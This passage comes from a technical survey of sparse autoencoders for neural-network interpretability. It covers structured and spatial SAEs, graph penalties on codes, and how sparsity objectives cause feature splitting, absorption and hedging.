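Mendoza-Smith attributes the results to diverse supports. The clustered masks provide evidence for this only at d = 200, where their design is extreme. The pruned masks show that coordinates chosen from the data work better than random ones.

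The restriction did not make atoms easier to interpret. Two language models rated 25 atoms from each of three SAEs on Pythia-70M, without being told which SAE an atom came from. They scored from 1 to 5 how well the texts that activated each atom fitted a single theme. The averages were 3.59 for the dense SAE, 3.72 for the Expander SAE with d = 200 and 2.83 for the one with d = 7. The first two averages are too close to distinguish with so few atoms, but the d = 7 SAE, which saves the most storage, was clearly worse.

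### Local in the network, local in the world

An atom with seven nonzero entries is local in the network's coordinates, but those entries don't mark out a region the way a graph wavelet's do. If a graph's nodes are weather stations, with edges between nearby ones, a wavelet's nonzero entries cover a region on a map. The coordinates of an activation have no such layout. Coordinates 812 and 813 aren't neighbors in any useful sense, and neither refers to a place in the text. An expander mask also selects an atom's coordinates at random, so the seven have nothing in common before training.

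The expander SAEs above use activations from the residual stream, the vector to which each layer of a language model adds its output. Brzozowski and Chung point out that the coordinates of this vector are arbitrary. Rotating them and adjusting the model's weights to compensate would leave its predictions unchanged. After a typical rotation, an atom with seven nonzero entries would have 2,048. By contrast, a wavelet would still cover the same region if the weather stations were renumbered.

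In practice the coordinates are not completely interchangeable. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that Adam and similar training algorithms, which adjust the step size separately for each parameter, produce extremely large values in a few coordinates. But *S2D* (2026) cites evidence that rotating the coordinates removes these outliers without harming performance. A coordinate that stands out after training therefore need not represent anything meaningful.

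Labelling an expander atom therefore requires the same work as labelling any other SAE atom. One atom with d = 30 was active on the first part of contractions, such as "doesn" in "doesn't". Mendoza-Smith identified this pattern from the texts that activated the atom, and a list of its 30 coordinates would not have revealed it.

### SAE neural operators

In an image, coordinates correspond to places. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) use this layout by replacing each atom with a convolution kernel, a pattern that the decoder can place anywhere in the image. Each kernel has a map with a coefficient for every position, so the code records which patterns are present and where. The encoder applies TopK twice, first to choose the kernels whose maps are largest overall, and then to choose positions within each of those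 maps.

DUNL's kernels are similar, but they are lists of values at fixed time steps. Tolooshams and colleagues instead describe each kernel by the strengths and phases of a limited number of waves. If W꜀ holds these numbers for kernel c, z꜀ is its map, and F is the Fourier transform, the reconstruction is

F⁻¹(W₁ · Fz₁ + W₂ · Fz₂ + …).

At a single resolution, this computes the same thing as an ordinary convolutional SAE, because multiplying Fourier transforms is equivalent to convolving the originals. The two differ when the resolution changes. A kernel seven pixels wide covers a quarter of the width of an image 28 pixels across but only a sixteenth of the same image at 112 pixels, while a wave that completes one cycle across the image does so at either resolution.

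Tolooshams and colleagues trained their SAE on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and it still reconstructed them accurately at up to 112 by 112. A standard SAE's error rose sharply beyond the training resolution. Rotating the images also increased the standard SAE's error by a much larger proportion. On synthetic data made from five known kernels, their SAE found the correct positions at a higher resolution than it was trained on, while a convolutional SAE failed. So in these tests the restriction improved the fit to new data, because it matched how the data were made.

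On natural images, the kernels learned from small patches looked like waves, and those learned from larger images looked like edge detectors. They still looked this way when Tolooshams and colleagues varied the number of active kernels, whereas a standard SAE's atoms changed drastically. Stability here means that the kernels change little across these settings, not that separate training runs agree. The Fourier form may be only part of the reason, because convolutional SAEs also became more stable in this sense as their kernels shrank from 20 by 20 pixels to 8 by 8. Confining a pattern to a small area therefore has a similar effect.

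The new SAE also used fewer kernels across the dataset than the standard one used atoms, which Tolooshams and colleagues interpret as more efficient use of concepts. The comparison depends on what one counts, since an edge detector that appears in 50 positions is one kernel in the new SAE but 50 atoms in a standard one. The single kernel is easier to label, and its map shows where the edge occurs. However, the researchers judged the patterns by eye and by how concentrated their values were, and neither method tests whether a pattern matches a concept beyond "edge" or "wave".

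They trained only on synthetic signals and images, leaving the activations of large models to future work. An image model's activations still form a grid of patches, so a kernel could have a location on that grid. A language model's activation for a single token has no such grid, and a pattern sliding along its coordinates would follow an arbitrary order.

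## Linking codes across a graph

Wavelets and the polynomial patterns of Thanou and colleagues use a graph's edges to shape the atoms. Other methods learn unrestricted atoms and use the graph to constrain the codes, adding a training penalty when connected nodes have different coefficients. These methods assume that neighbours usually share concepts, as two adjacent patches of the same wall do.

### The Laplacian penalty on codes

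Suppose an image model divides a photograph into patches, and an SAE encodes each patch's activation. If zᵢ is the code for patch i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge between patches i and j, the Laplacian penalty is

γ Σ wᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²,

where the sum covers all the edges and γ sets the penalty's strength. For a single atom, the sum is the familiar fᵀLf, with f listing the atom's coefficients at all the patches.

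For four patches in a row, joined by three edges of weight 1, with γ = 1, the Laplacian penalty is 0 for an atom with coefficients 1, 1, 1, 1. It is 3 for an atom with coefficients 1, 0, 1, 0, which change across every edge. The L1 penalty reverses this ranking, with values of 4 and 2. It is also 2 for 1, 1, 0, 0, so it doesn't distinguish a connected region from scattered patches. The Laplacian penalty for the connected region is only 1.

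Because the Laplacian penalty squares differences, it favors gradual changes over abrupt ones. Softening an atom's coefficients from 1, 1, 0, 0 to 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 cuts the Laplacian penalty from 1 to 0.33 and leaves the L1 penalty at 2, but the atom is now active on three patches instead of two. The penalty can therefore blur real boundaries and make codes less sparse. If γ is too large, training gives every patch in an image nearly the same code.

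The penalty compares one atom's coefficients across several inputs if the graph's nodes are patches or data samples, and the activity of several units on one input if the nodes are hidden units.

### Hidden units on a grid

The hidden units of a network usually have no meaningful order. *Interpretable Neuron Structuring with Graph Spectral Regularization* (Tong, van Dijk and colleagues, 2018) gives them one by placing a layer's units on a graph and applying the Laplacian penalty to their activity. Connected units then tend to respond to similar inputs.

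One experiment arranged a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier as an 8 by 8 grid. After training, most digits activated their own region of the grid. When the network mistook a 9 for a 7, the region for 7 was active too, which gave a visible hint of the error.

The graph can also come from the network itself. Tong and colleagues first trained an autoencoder without the penalty, then repeatedly linked units with similar activity and retrained it with the penalty. They applied this to gene activity in more than 4,000 developing mouse brain cells. The 20 hidden units formed six groups, which they matched to cell types using known marker genes. Because the procedure reinforces any grouping it starts with, the groups would be weak evidence without the marker genes.

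The graph penalty did not measurably reduce accuracy on handwritten digits. Tong and colleagues report an average test accuracy over ten runs of 98.0% with it and 97.5% without it, with standard deviations of 0.3 points. The network also reached 98.0% with an ordinary penalty on squared activity. The graph penalty lengthened each training step from 233 to 266 milliseconds. However, they chose its strength by cross-validation and note that stronger penalties reduce the network's capacity. A strength that suits accuracy may not give the clearest map.

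This kind of smoothness works against sparsity. On a grid where each unit has four neighbours, a single interior unit with activity 1 incurs a penalty of 4. Spreading the same total over a block of four units, at 0.25 each, reduces the penalty to 0.5. The penalty therefore favours using several units for one concept, and a person must label regions of the grid instead of single units.

### Images and atoms in one graph

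Huml, Tasissa and Ba (2023), in *Sparse, Geometric Autoencoder Models of V1*, put both the inputs and the atoms on a graph. They wanted to improve Olshausen and Field's account of the primary visual cortex (V1). Compared with recordings from macaques, ordinary sparse coding learns too many elongated, striped atoms and too few blob-like ones.

Their autoencoder requires the coefficients for each image patch to be nonnegative and to sum to 1. The L1 penalty is then always 1 and can't favour sparse codes, so they use a weighted version,

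Σ zⱼ ‖x − dⱼ‖²,

which charges more for atoms that are further from the input. For example, take the one-dimensional input 2 and atoms at 0, 1, 3 and 4. Using half of the atom at 1 and half of the atom at 3 reconstructs the input and costs 1. Using half of 0 and half of 4 also reconstructs it, but costs 4. The penalty therefore favours codes made from a few nearby atoms.

This is a Laplacian penalty on a graph that links every input to every atom. Unlike in an ordinary Laplacian penalty, the coefficients are the edge weights, and the penalty compares the positions of inputs and atoms. Training can reduce it by changing the code or moving the atoms. Huml and colleagues also tried an ordinary Laplacian penalty that linked each patch to its four nearest neighbours. They note that it constrains only the codes.

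With an unrolled encoder of 15 steps, the weighted penalty produced more blob-like atoms. Their spatial phases, which describe how light and dark areas are arranged within each atom, became more varied and more symmetrically distributed, as in the macaque data. In *Clustering Inductive Biases with Unrolled Networks* (Huml, Tasissa and Ba, 2024), the codes for handwritten digits also formed visible clusters. These results are evidence that the model describes V1 better. The experiments did not test whether blobs are easier to name than stripes.

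### Similar songs and adjacent words

Linking similar inputs can make sparse codes more robust, because a code that changes little between similar inputs also changes little when noise alters an input slightly. In *Structured Auto-Encoder with application to Music Genre Recognition*, Defferrard (2015) trained a sparse autoencoder with a graph that joined similar samples of music. The graph improved genre classification by 2%, and by 8% when 10% perturbations corrupted the data.

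In text, the simplest graph is a chain that joins each token to the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) assume that the topic of a passage changes slowly while grammar changes from word to word, so they encourage smoothness in only 20% of the atoms and leave the rest free to follow individual tokens. Their training loss rewards similar codes for adjacent tokens. It also rewards different codes for tokens from different texts, which discourages the model from giving every token the same code.

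The contrast between texts mattered. Replacing this loss with the squared difference between adjacent codes, which only encourages smoothness, made simple classifiers using the codes 7 percentage points worse at identifying a question's subject and 10 points worse at identifying which question a token came from.

### Why ordinary SAE losses ignore patch layout

Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, apply the idea to image patches. They observe that an SAE's atom for "grass" or "ceiling" often has holes in its activation map, with different atoms active on neighbouring patches of the same surface. They attribute this partly to the training loss.

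An ordinary SAE's loss for an image is a sum with one term per patch, containing that patch's reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. Shuffling the patches and their codes together reorders the terms without changing their total. The loss is therefore the same for a photograph and a scrambled copy of it, and no term favours similar codes for neighbouring patches.

Mencattini and colleagues also give a probabilistic version, adapted from the argument about language in *Priors in Time* (2025). Minimizing squared error plus a penalty is equivalent to finding the most probable code under a certain prior belief about codes. When the penalty is a sum over patches, the prior is a product over patches, so it treats their codes as independent.

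Real activations aren't independent. In the image model DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image did. An ordinary SAE may still produce coherent maps, because the image model mixes information between patches, so each activation already contains information about its surroundings. The proof shows only that the SAE's loss doesn't further reward using the layout.

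### Smooth and local codes

Penalising every difference between neighbours would also suppress small objects and boundaries. Mencattini and colleagues' method, Spatial-SAE, therefore splits each patch's code into a smooth part sᵢ, which should resemble the neighbours' smooth parts, and a local part rᵢ, which should differ from the neighbours' local parts. With all edge weights equal to 1, the loss for one image is

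½ Σ ‖xᵢ − D(sᵢ + rᵢ)‖² + L1 penalties on s and r + (γ/2)[Σ ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²].

The sums with both i and j cover the edges, and the others cover the patches. Because of the minus sign, greater contrast between neighbouring local codes lowers the loss. Training could then lower the loss forever by making those codes larger, so the term with κ, the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, penalizes their size. For four patches in a row, κ is 3.41. The table shows how much one atom's coefficients add to the loss in this case, leaving out the factor γ/2.

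| Coefficients on the four patches | Cost in the smooth code | Cost in the local code |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 13.66 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 5.83 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3.83 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.41 |

A concept that covers the whole row is much cheaper in the smooth code, and one confined to a single interior patch is cheaper in the local code. (The actual training loss divides each graph penalty by the number of atoms in its part of the dictionary, which changes the balance.)

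The tests on DINOv2 use a grid of 16 by 16 patches, in which every patch away from the border has 12 neighbours. To encode a patch, Spatial-SAE takes these steps:

1. Collect the neighbours' activations, leaving out the patch's own.
2. Encode the neighbours' average, and use it to decide how much weight each neighbour should get. An attention layer does this, as in a language model.
3. Combine the neighbours with these weights and sparsify the result. This gives the smooth code.
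4. Reconstruct the patch from the smooth code and subtract the result from the patch's actual activation.
5. Encode the remainder with a second encoder and sparsify it. This gives the local code.
6. Add the two reconstructions together.

The smooth and local codes use separate atoms. In the TopK version, 14 of the 16 active atoms come from a smooth dictionary of 2,688 and the other two from a local dictionary of 384.

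### Tests with known concepts

Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic grids with 256 known concepts. They made some concepts cover broad areas by smoothing random noise, and arranged others in small, alternating patterns. They compared Spatial-SAE with an ordinary SAE 300 times for each of four encoders. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE outperformed the ordinary SAE.

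| Measure | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of true concepts (MCC) | 85.7% | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Less polysemantic atoms | 87.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Active in the right places (F1) | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Explained variance | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The win rate averages 96% across the first three measures, but the comparison was very uneven. Spatial-SAE received the true smooth and local parts of the data as separate inputs, which no one has for a real network, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum.

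A further experiment with TopK separates the benefit of the extra information from that of the graph penalty. Across 159 settings, a model that received the separate parts but had no graph penalty beat the ordinary SAE 98% to 99% of the time on the three concept measures. Adding a weak graph penalty improved on that model in 91% to 96% of settings, while a penalty ten times stronger improved on it in 64% to 79%. The graph penalty helps when its strength is right, but the win rates in the table mostly reflect the extra information.

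### Tests on DINOv2

On real activations, Spatial-SAE has to estimate the split for itself. Mencattini and colleagues used photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have labelled every pixel with a class such as "wall" or "car". They measured two things:

- **Normalized F1.** For each class, they found the atom whose active patches best matched the labelled area. They divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect the class from the same activations. A score of 100 means that the single atom does as well as the probe.
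- **Region coherence.** They measured how much more similar the codes of two patches are when the patches belong to the same labelled region than when they belong to different ones. They compared pairs the same distance apart, since nearby patches tend to be similar anyway.

With a TopK encoder, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9 and normalized F1 from 57.5 to 65.4. All four encoders improved on both measures, but they reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

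| Encoder, 16 active atoms | Normalized F1: ordinary | Normalized F1: Spatial-SAE | Explained variance: ordinary | Explained variance: Spatial-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| ReLU | 50.5 | 55.5 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

Mencattini and colleagues expected this loss, because they hold that better reconstruction can require atoms that mix concepts. In their results at other active counts, an ordinary TopK SAE with 8 active atoms and a Spatial-SAE with 64 both have an explained variance of 0.61, with normalized F1 scores of 58.0 and 61.0 respectively. At equal reconstruction, Spatial-SAE's advantage shrinks from about eight points to three, and it needs eight times as many active atoms to get it.

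The gains carried over to COCO-Stuff, another labelled collection of photographs. Without further tuning, normalized F1 rose by 1.4 to 7.1 points, depending on the encoder, and region coherence by 6.5 to 9.0.

The split between smooth and local codes seems to matter. Applying the Laplacian penalty to an undivided code gave slightly higher region coherence on average, but at the penalty strength used in the main tests its normalized F1 was about six points lower. Increasing the strength from 0.01 to 0.1 raised region coherence by a median of 16 points but lowered normalized F1 by 43. Smooth codes can therefore follow the outlines of regions even when no single atom identifies what is in them.

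### What the reconstruction loses

The missing variance is mostly in patterns that change quickly from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues split the reconstruction error by spatial frequency, using the eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. The ordinary SAE's lead in explained variance was 0.11 at low frequencies and 0.37 at high ones.

They argue that concepts do not occur at these high frequencies. As evidence, they compared the codes with the labelled areas. At the highest frequencies, the share of variation in ordinary codes was more than four times that in the labels, while the share in Spatial-SAE's codes was much closer to that in the labels.

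This assumes that the labels list the network's concepts. People who label photographs mark whole objects and surfaces, whose maps are mostly smooth, but the network may also represent other things. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a tight cluster of atoms in DINO models for the borders of objects. A border is thin, so its map changes quickly across the grid. The local code can include such atoms, but in the TopK version only two can be active on each patch.

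### A language model as rater

Mencattini and colleagues also used Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to rate the best-matching atom for each class in each SAE. They gave the model the seven images that activated the atom most, with the active patches highlighted. The model wrote a description and gave two scores from 1 to 10, one for whether the highlighted areas showed a single concept and one for how completely and tightly they covered it. The researchers withheld which SAE the atom came from and which class it was supposed to match.

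Both scores were higher for Spatial-SAE with every encoder. On COCO-Stuff, the score for a single concept rose by 0.14 to 0.73 and the score for coverage by 0.34 to 0.74. The ratings used one training run of each SAE and no human raters.

The coverage score is close to a direct measure of smoothness, since the rater must mark down maps that are scattered or have gaps. The single-concept score is more informative because a patchy map could still score high if its patches all showed the same thing. Yet smoother codes don't always score better on this kind of test. Bhalla and colleagues asked a language model to predict from an atom's description which texts would activate it. On Pythia-160M, their smoother SAE scored 0.81 and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85. On Gemma-2-2B, both scored 0.83.

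### Readable maps and faithful maps

A map that covers an object without holes is easy to read, but a faithful map shows where the network's activations carry the concept. Filling a hole makes the map more faithful only if the activations carry the concept there and the SAE missed it.

This is probably the case for some holes. The linear probe detects a class from each patch's own activation, so the information was available wherever the probe succeeds but an ordinary SAE's best atom is inactive. The rise in normalized F1 suggests that Spatial-SAE recovers part of that information.

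Other holes may be real. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that large image models like DINOv2 use some redundant patches to store information about the whole image, discarding what the patch itself shows. A smooth map would then put "sky" on a patch where the network no longer represents the sky. The DINOv2 model in these tests has registers, extra tokens that give the network another place to store this information. Registers reduce the problem, but *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) warns that they may not be enough at larger scales.

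A faithful map may lie outside the object. *Into the Rabbit Hull* describes "Elsewhere" atoms, which activate away from an object but only when that object is in the image. They are among the most important atoms for classifying many kinds of object. Normalized F1 would give such an atom a low score for the object's class, even if the atom described the network accurately.

Spatial-SAE's encoder adds another risk because it computes a patch's smooth code without using the patch itself. If a thin pole stands in front of a wall, the neighbouring patches all show wall, and the smooth code may mark the pole's patch as wall too. Most of the improvement doesn't depend on this design. A version that computed the smooth code from the patch's own activation had a normalized F1 only about two points lower, and adding the graph penalty to that version raised its score by a median of 6.5 points. That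 version may be safer for finding out what a particular patch contains.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that atoms for concepts are often active at scattered positions in a passage of text. Here too, it is unclear whether the SAE misses the concept at the positions in between or the language model represents it only at some tokens.

Changing the activations gives better evidence than looking at maps. Bhalla and colleagues added individual atoms to a language model's activations and checked whether the concept appeared in its output and whether the text still made sense. Averaged over 30 atoms, their smoother SAE gave a better combination of the two than ordinary SAEs, so these directions affect what the model writes. But the method adds an atom throughout the text, which favours atoms that are normally active for long stretches. It also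 can't show whether the original map was right about any particular token.

One could test Spatial-SAE's maps by removing an atom's direction only from the patches where its map fills a hole, then seeing what changes. Mencattini and colleagues did not try this. They took their activations from DINOv2's final layer, so there was no later layer in which to measure an effect. The test would need an earlier layer, or another program that uses DINOv2's output.

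## How a sparsity objective can merge or split concepts

Spatial-SAE uses neighbouring patches to fill holes in an atom's map. But the sparsity objective itself can also cause a hole, when the code that minimizes the objective leaves a general atom inactive because a more specific one is active. The same objective can split one concept among several atoms or mix two concepts in one atom. Even a perfect encoder and unlimited data would not prevent these effects.

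### Cheaper codes for two concepts

In the three-atom example, the 45-degree atom gave the code with the lowest sparsity penalty for (1, 1), even if the input contained two concepts, at 0 and 90 degrees. Training also chooses the atoms, so it can learn a merged atom like this even when there are only as many atoms as concepts. Suppose the horizontal concept is a parent, such as "dog", and the vertical one is its child, such as "labrador", which never occurs without it. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, the inputs are (1, 0) 20% of the time, (1, 1) 5% of the time and (0, 0) the other 75%. The table gives averages over all inputs for four possible dictionaries, using the best nonnegative code for each input and no constant offset.

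| Dictionary | Squared error | L1 | Active count |
|---|---|---|---|
| One atom: (1, 0) | 0.050 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One atom: (0.97, 0.23) | 0.038 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two atoms: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Two atoms: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

Suppose a child concept, "labrador", occurs only alongside its parent, "dog". With two atoms, the sparsity penalty is lower if one atom represents the parent and the other represents a mixture of parent and child. The "dog" atom is then inactive on every labrador, which is called feature absorption. With one atom, the error is lowest when the atom's direction is shifted from the parent towards the child, which is called hedging. The uniqueness theorems don't rule out absorption here, because they require combinations varied enough to isolate each concept, and the child never occurs alone.

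### Feature splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, several specific atoms in a larger dictionary replace a general atom from a smaller one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, recalls an early example in which an atom for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into atoms for its digits, its letters and encoded ASCII characters. The specific atoms can be easy to name, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) warns that a dictionary with separate atoms for commas, full stops and question marks may have none for punctuation in general, which may be the category that affects the model's behaviour.

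*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect for independent concepts, called feature composition. A single active atom for "red triangle" replaces separate active atoms for "red" and "triangle". Covering ten colours and ten shapes this way takes 100 atoms, one for each combination, instead of 20, so larger dictionaries can hold more of these combined atoms.

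Absorption is harder to notice because the general atom survives with exceptions. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that it lowers the L1 penalty. They let the child's atom take on a share δ of the parent's direction, while the encoder reduces the parent's coefficient by δ whenever the child is present. The reconstruction stays exact for every δ from 0 to 1, but the L1 cost of an input containing both concepts falls from 2 to 1. (The proof doesn't hold atoms to length one. If it did, the cost would still fall, to 1.41.)

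In another experiment, SAEs trained on four perpendicular concepts recovered all four when the concepts were independent. When one concept (the child) could occur only with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent. When 5% of the child's occurrences were without the parent, the parent was only partially absorbed, with a coefficient of 1 when it occurred alone and 0.67 when both were present. Absorption also occurred in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty.

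To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues asked Gemma-2-2B for the first letters of words. One SAE had an atom that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". An atom specific to the word "short" was active instead. This second atom's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction a linear probe used to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the general atom's similarity. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed roughly as much of the probe's direction.

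Setting the "short" atom to zero affected the model's answer far more than removing any other atom did. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the atom. This is strong evidence that the model was using spelling information that the label "short" does not cover.

They then counted the words on which every atom for the correct letter was inactive, the probe still succeeded, and one other atom dominated the model's answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and was more common in wider and sparser ones. The count misses cases where the general atom is weakly active or several atoms share its role. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, extends the measure to both cases.

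Absorption also occurs with concepts other than spelling. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the 300-atom SAE, one atom was active on female words and names. In the 1,000-atom SAE, the corresponding atom was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own atom.

### Nested and tree-shaped SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues proposed the Matryoshka SAE as a remedy. It orders the atoms and trains several dictionaries at once, each containing all the atoms of the smaller ones. The loss sums the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, so the first atoms must reconstruct each input without the later, more specific ones.

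In the example, suppose the inner dictionary contains only the "dog" atom. If that atom did not activate on labradors, the inner dictionary's average error would rise from 0.05 to 0.10. This increase discourages absorption even though the full dictionary could reconstruct the input without the "dog" atom.

Bussmann and colleagues trained an SAE with five nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, the largest with 65,536 atoms. With 40 active atoms, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one atom per first letter on average, compared with three for the ordinary SAE. But it explained slightly less variance (0.70 instead of 0.72) and took about 50% longer to train.

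A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which atoms are parents of which others. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns atoms to parents in the encoder and allows a child to be active only when its parent is. A child therefore can't absorb its own parent, although an atom elsewhere in the tree still could. During training, the method periodically moves inactive children to parents whose inputs have large errors.

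Two atoms can be active together without being parent and child. Cao and colleagues found that an atom for times, such as "today" and "morning", was always active when an atom for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. The time atom was only weakly active on the party words, and the concepts were unrelated. They therefore also require both atoms to point towards the child's concept, which they identify with a linear probe. The training loss encourages this by making each level of the tree improve on the reconstruction from the levels above.

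On GPT-2 Small, with about 24,000 atoms, Tree SAEs did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and splitting, explained more variance, and had more parent-child pairs that passed both tests. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but did worse than ordinary TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. The main drawback of the tree is that many atoms are never active. Some of its assigned pairs also fail the second test.

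### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but increases hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained a one-atom SAE on a parent and child with the same probabilities as in the table. The atom's component along the child was about a quarter of its component along the parent, which matches the tilted atom in the table. A stronger L1 penalty did not reduce the hedging, because an atom that includes some of the child isn't active more often.

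An atom can also mix two concepts that don't form a hierarchy. When the concepts were positively correlated, the atom mixed them unless the L1 penalty was high enough. When they were negatively correlated, the atom combined one concept with a negative amount of the other. When they were independent, the atom matched one concept correctly, and the decoder's constant offset included some of the other.

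Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measured hedging by adding 64 atoms to a trained SAE and continuing to train it. If the old atoms contained parts of the newly represented concepts, they should shift along the new atoms' directions as they lose those parts. They subtracted the shift along random directions and compared the result with that of an SAE trained for the same time without new atoms. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much greater in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536.

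Random directions may be too weak a control. Old and new atoms both tend to lie along directions where activations vary most, so ordinary training noise could also move the old atoms along the new ones. A case study gives more specific evidence. A single atom added to a dictionary of 8,192 learned to respond to stylesheets in web pages. The old atom that lost the most of the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link stylesheets and other files.

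The inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, and this causes hedging, which adds some of the child concept to the parent's encoder. In the example, tilting the inner dictionary's direction towards "labrador" reduces its error from 0.05 to 0.038. Absorption has the opposite effect and subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso give the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss so that the two effects offset each other. In a test with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 recovered the concepts almost perfectly. On Gemma, reducing the weight by a quarter at each step inward gave better results than both ordinary SAEs and evenly weighted Matryoshka SAEs on three standard tests. But a single weight can't always balance hedging and absorption for every parent and child.

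### What an optimal dictionary looks like

Dorrell derives these effects from the objective alone. He assumes squared error with an L1 penalty, unit-length atoms, nonnegative coefficients and no amortisation gap, then works out what must be true of any dictionary that no small change can improve.

In an optimal dictionary, the cosine similarity c between two atoms must satisfy a condition on their coefficients. Let s be the second atom's coefficient on an input and m its mean over all inputs. Then −c must lie between the smallest and largest values of (s − m)/m on the inputs where the first atom is inactive. If the second atom is active only when the first is, s is zero on all of those inputs, so every value is −1. So c must be 1, which means the two atoms are identical.

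An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain separate atoms for "dog" and "labrador" if every labrador activates both. Absorption satisfies the condition by replacing "dog" with "dog other than a labrador", and splitting satisfies it by using one atom per breed. Dorrell also shows that hedging occurs in an optimal dictionary with no "labrador" atom. The "dog" atom must then include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

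Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of atoms in an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small and found no violations on text like the SAE's training data, though violations appeared on French, German and computer code. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a single input on which the child is active without its parent can be enough. Still, the theory implies that if an SAE contains no strict parent-child pairs, the cause may be the training objective and not the language model.

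The theory also predicts that splitting continues as the dictionary grows. Whenever two different atoms reconstruct an input together, a single atom pointing straight at the input can produce the same reconstruction with a smaller L1 penalty. With unlimited atoms, the optimum therefore has one atom for each direction from the constant offset to an input, except for inputs so close to the offset that coding them would increase the L1 penalty more than it reduced the reconstruction error. For the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with an offset of zero, the three atoms point at 0, 90 and 45 degrees.

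Peng, Kleinberg and Garg report evidence in the other direction. In their example, someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. This saves effort at first, but describing a tree elsewhere then takes "sidewalktree" and a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Varied data can thus favour separate atoms. In their SAEs for text embeddings, dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 atoms best recovered word prefixes, places and species at every level of the hierarchy. Some parent concepts disappeared as the dictionary grew, then returned at larger sizes.

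The two theories describe different situations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg exclude dictionaries with nearly identical atoms and fix the maximum active count. Dorrell's limit allows near-duplicates and may need as many atoms as there are distinct inputs, far more than anyone trains. Splitting at moderate dictionary sizes therefore doesn't show that a parent is permanently lost, but whether it returns may depend on a well-chosen active count.

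### The price of single-concept atoms

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats an SAE as a way to send compressed messages. The rate is the average number of active atoms, and the distortion is the average squared error. The paper adds a measure of polysemanticity, which is zero for an atom that points along one concept and grows as the atom mixes several.

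Their general theorem shows that limiting polysemanticity cannot reduce the minimum achievable rate or distortion. This is true of any extra restriction, so the theorem doesn't establish that limiting polysemanticity ever increases either one by much. To find out when there is an increase, they assume perpendicular concepts that are either present or absent, no constant offsets, and atoms that are sums of whole concepts.

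Each time a single-concept atom is correctly active, it adds 1 to the active count and removes 1 from the squared error. An atom for two concepts removes 2 when both are present but adds only 1 to the active count. If a dictionary has only two atoms for three concepts, A, B and C, and one atom represents C, then using the other for A and B jointly is better than using it for B alone exactly when B occurs more often with A than without it.

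In this model, the choice of atoms depends on how often concepts occur together, which is not the same as correlation. If A and B are independent and each is present in 60% of inputs, they occur together in 36%, while B occurs without A in 24%. The objective favors the joint atom despite zero correlation. If each is present in 5% of inputs and they occur together in 2%, they are clearly correlated, but B occurs without A in 3%, so the objective does not favor the joint atom. *Feature Hedging* found no mixing of independent concepts, but its SAE had a constant offset that could represent the average of the missing concept.

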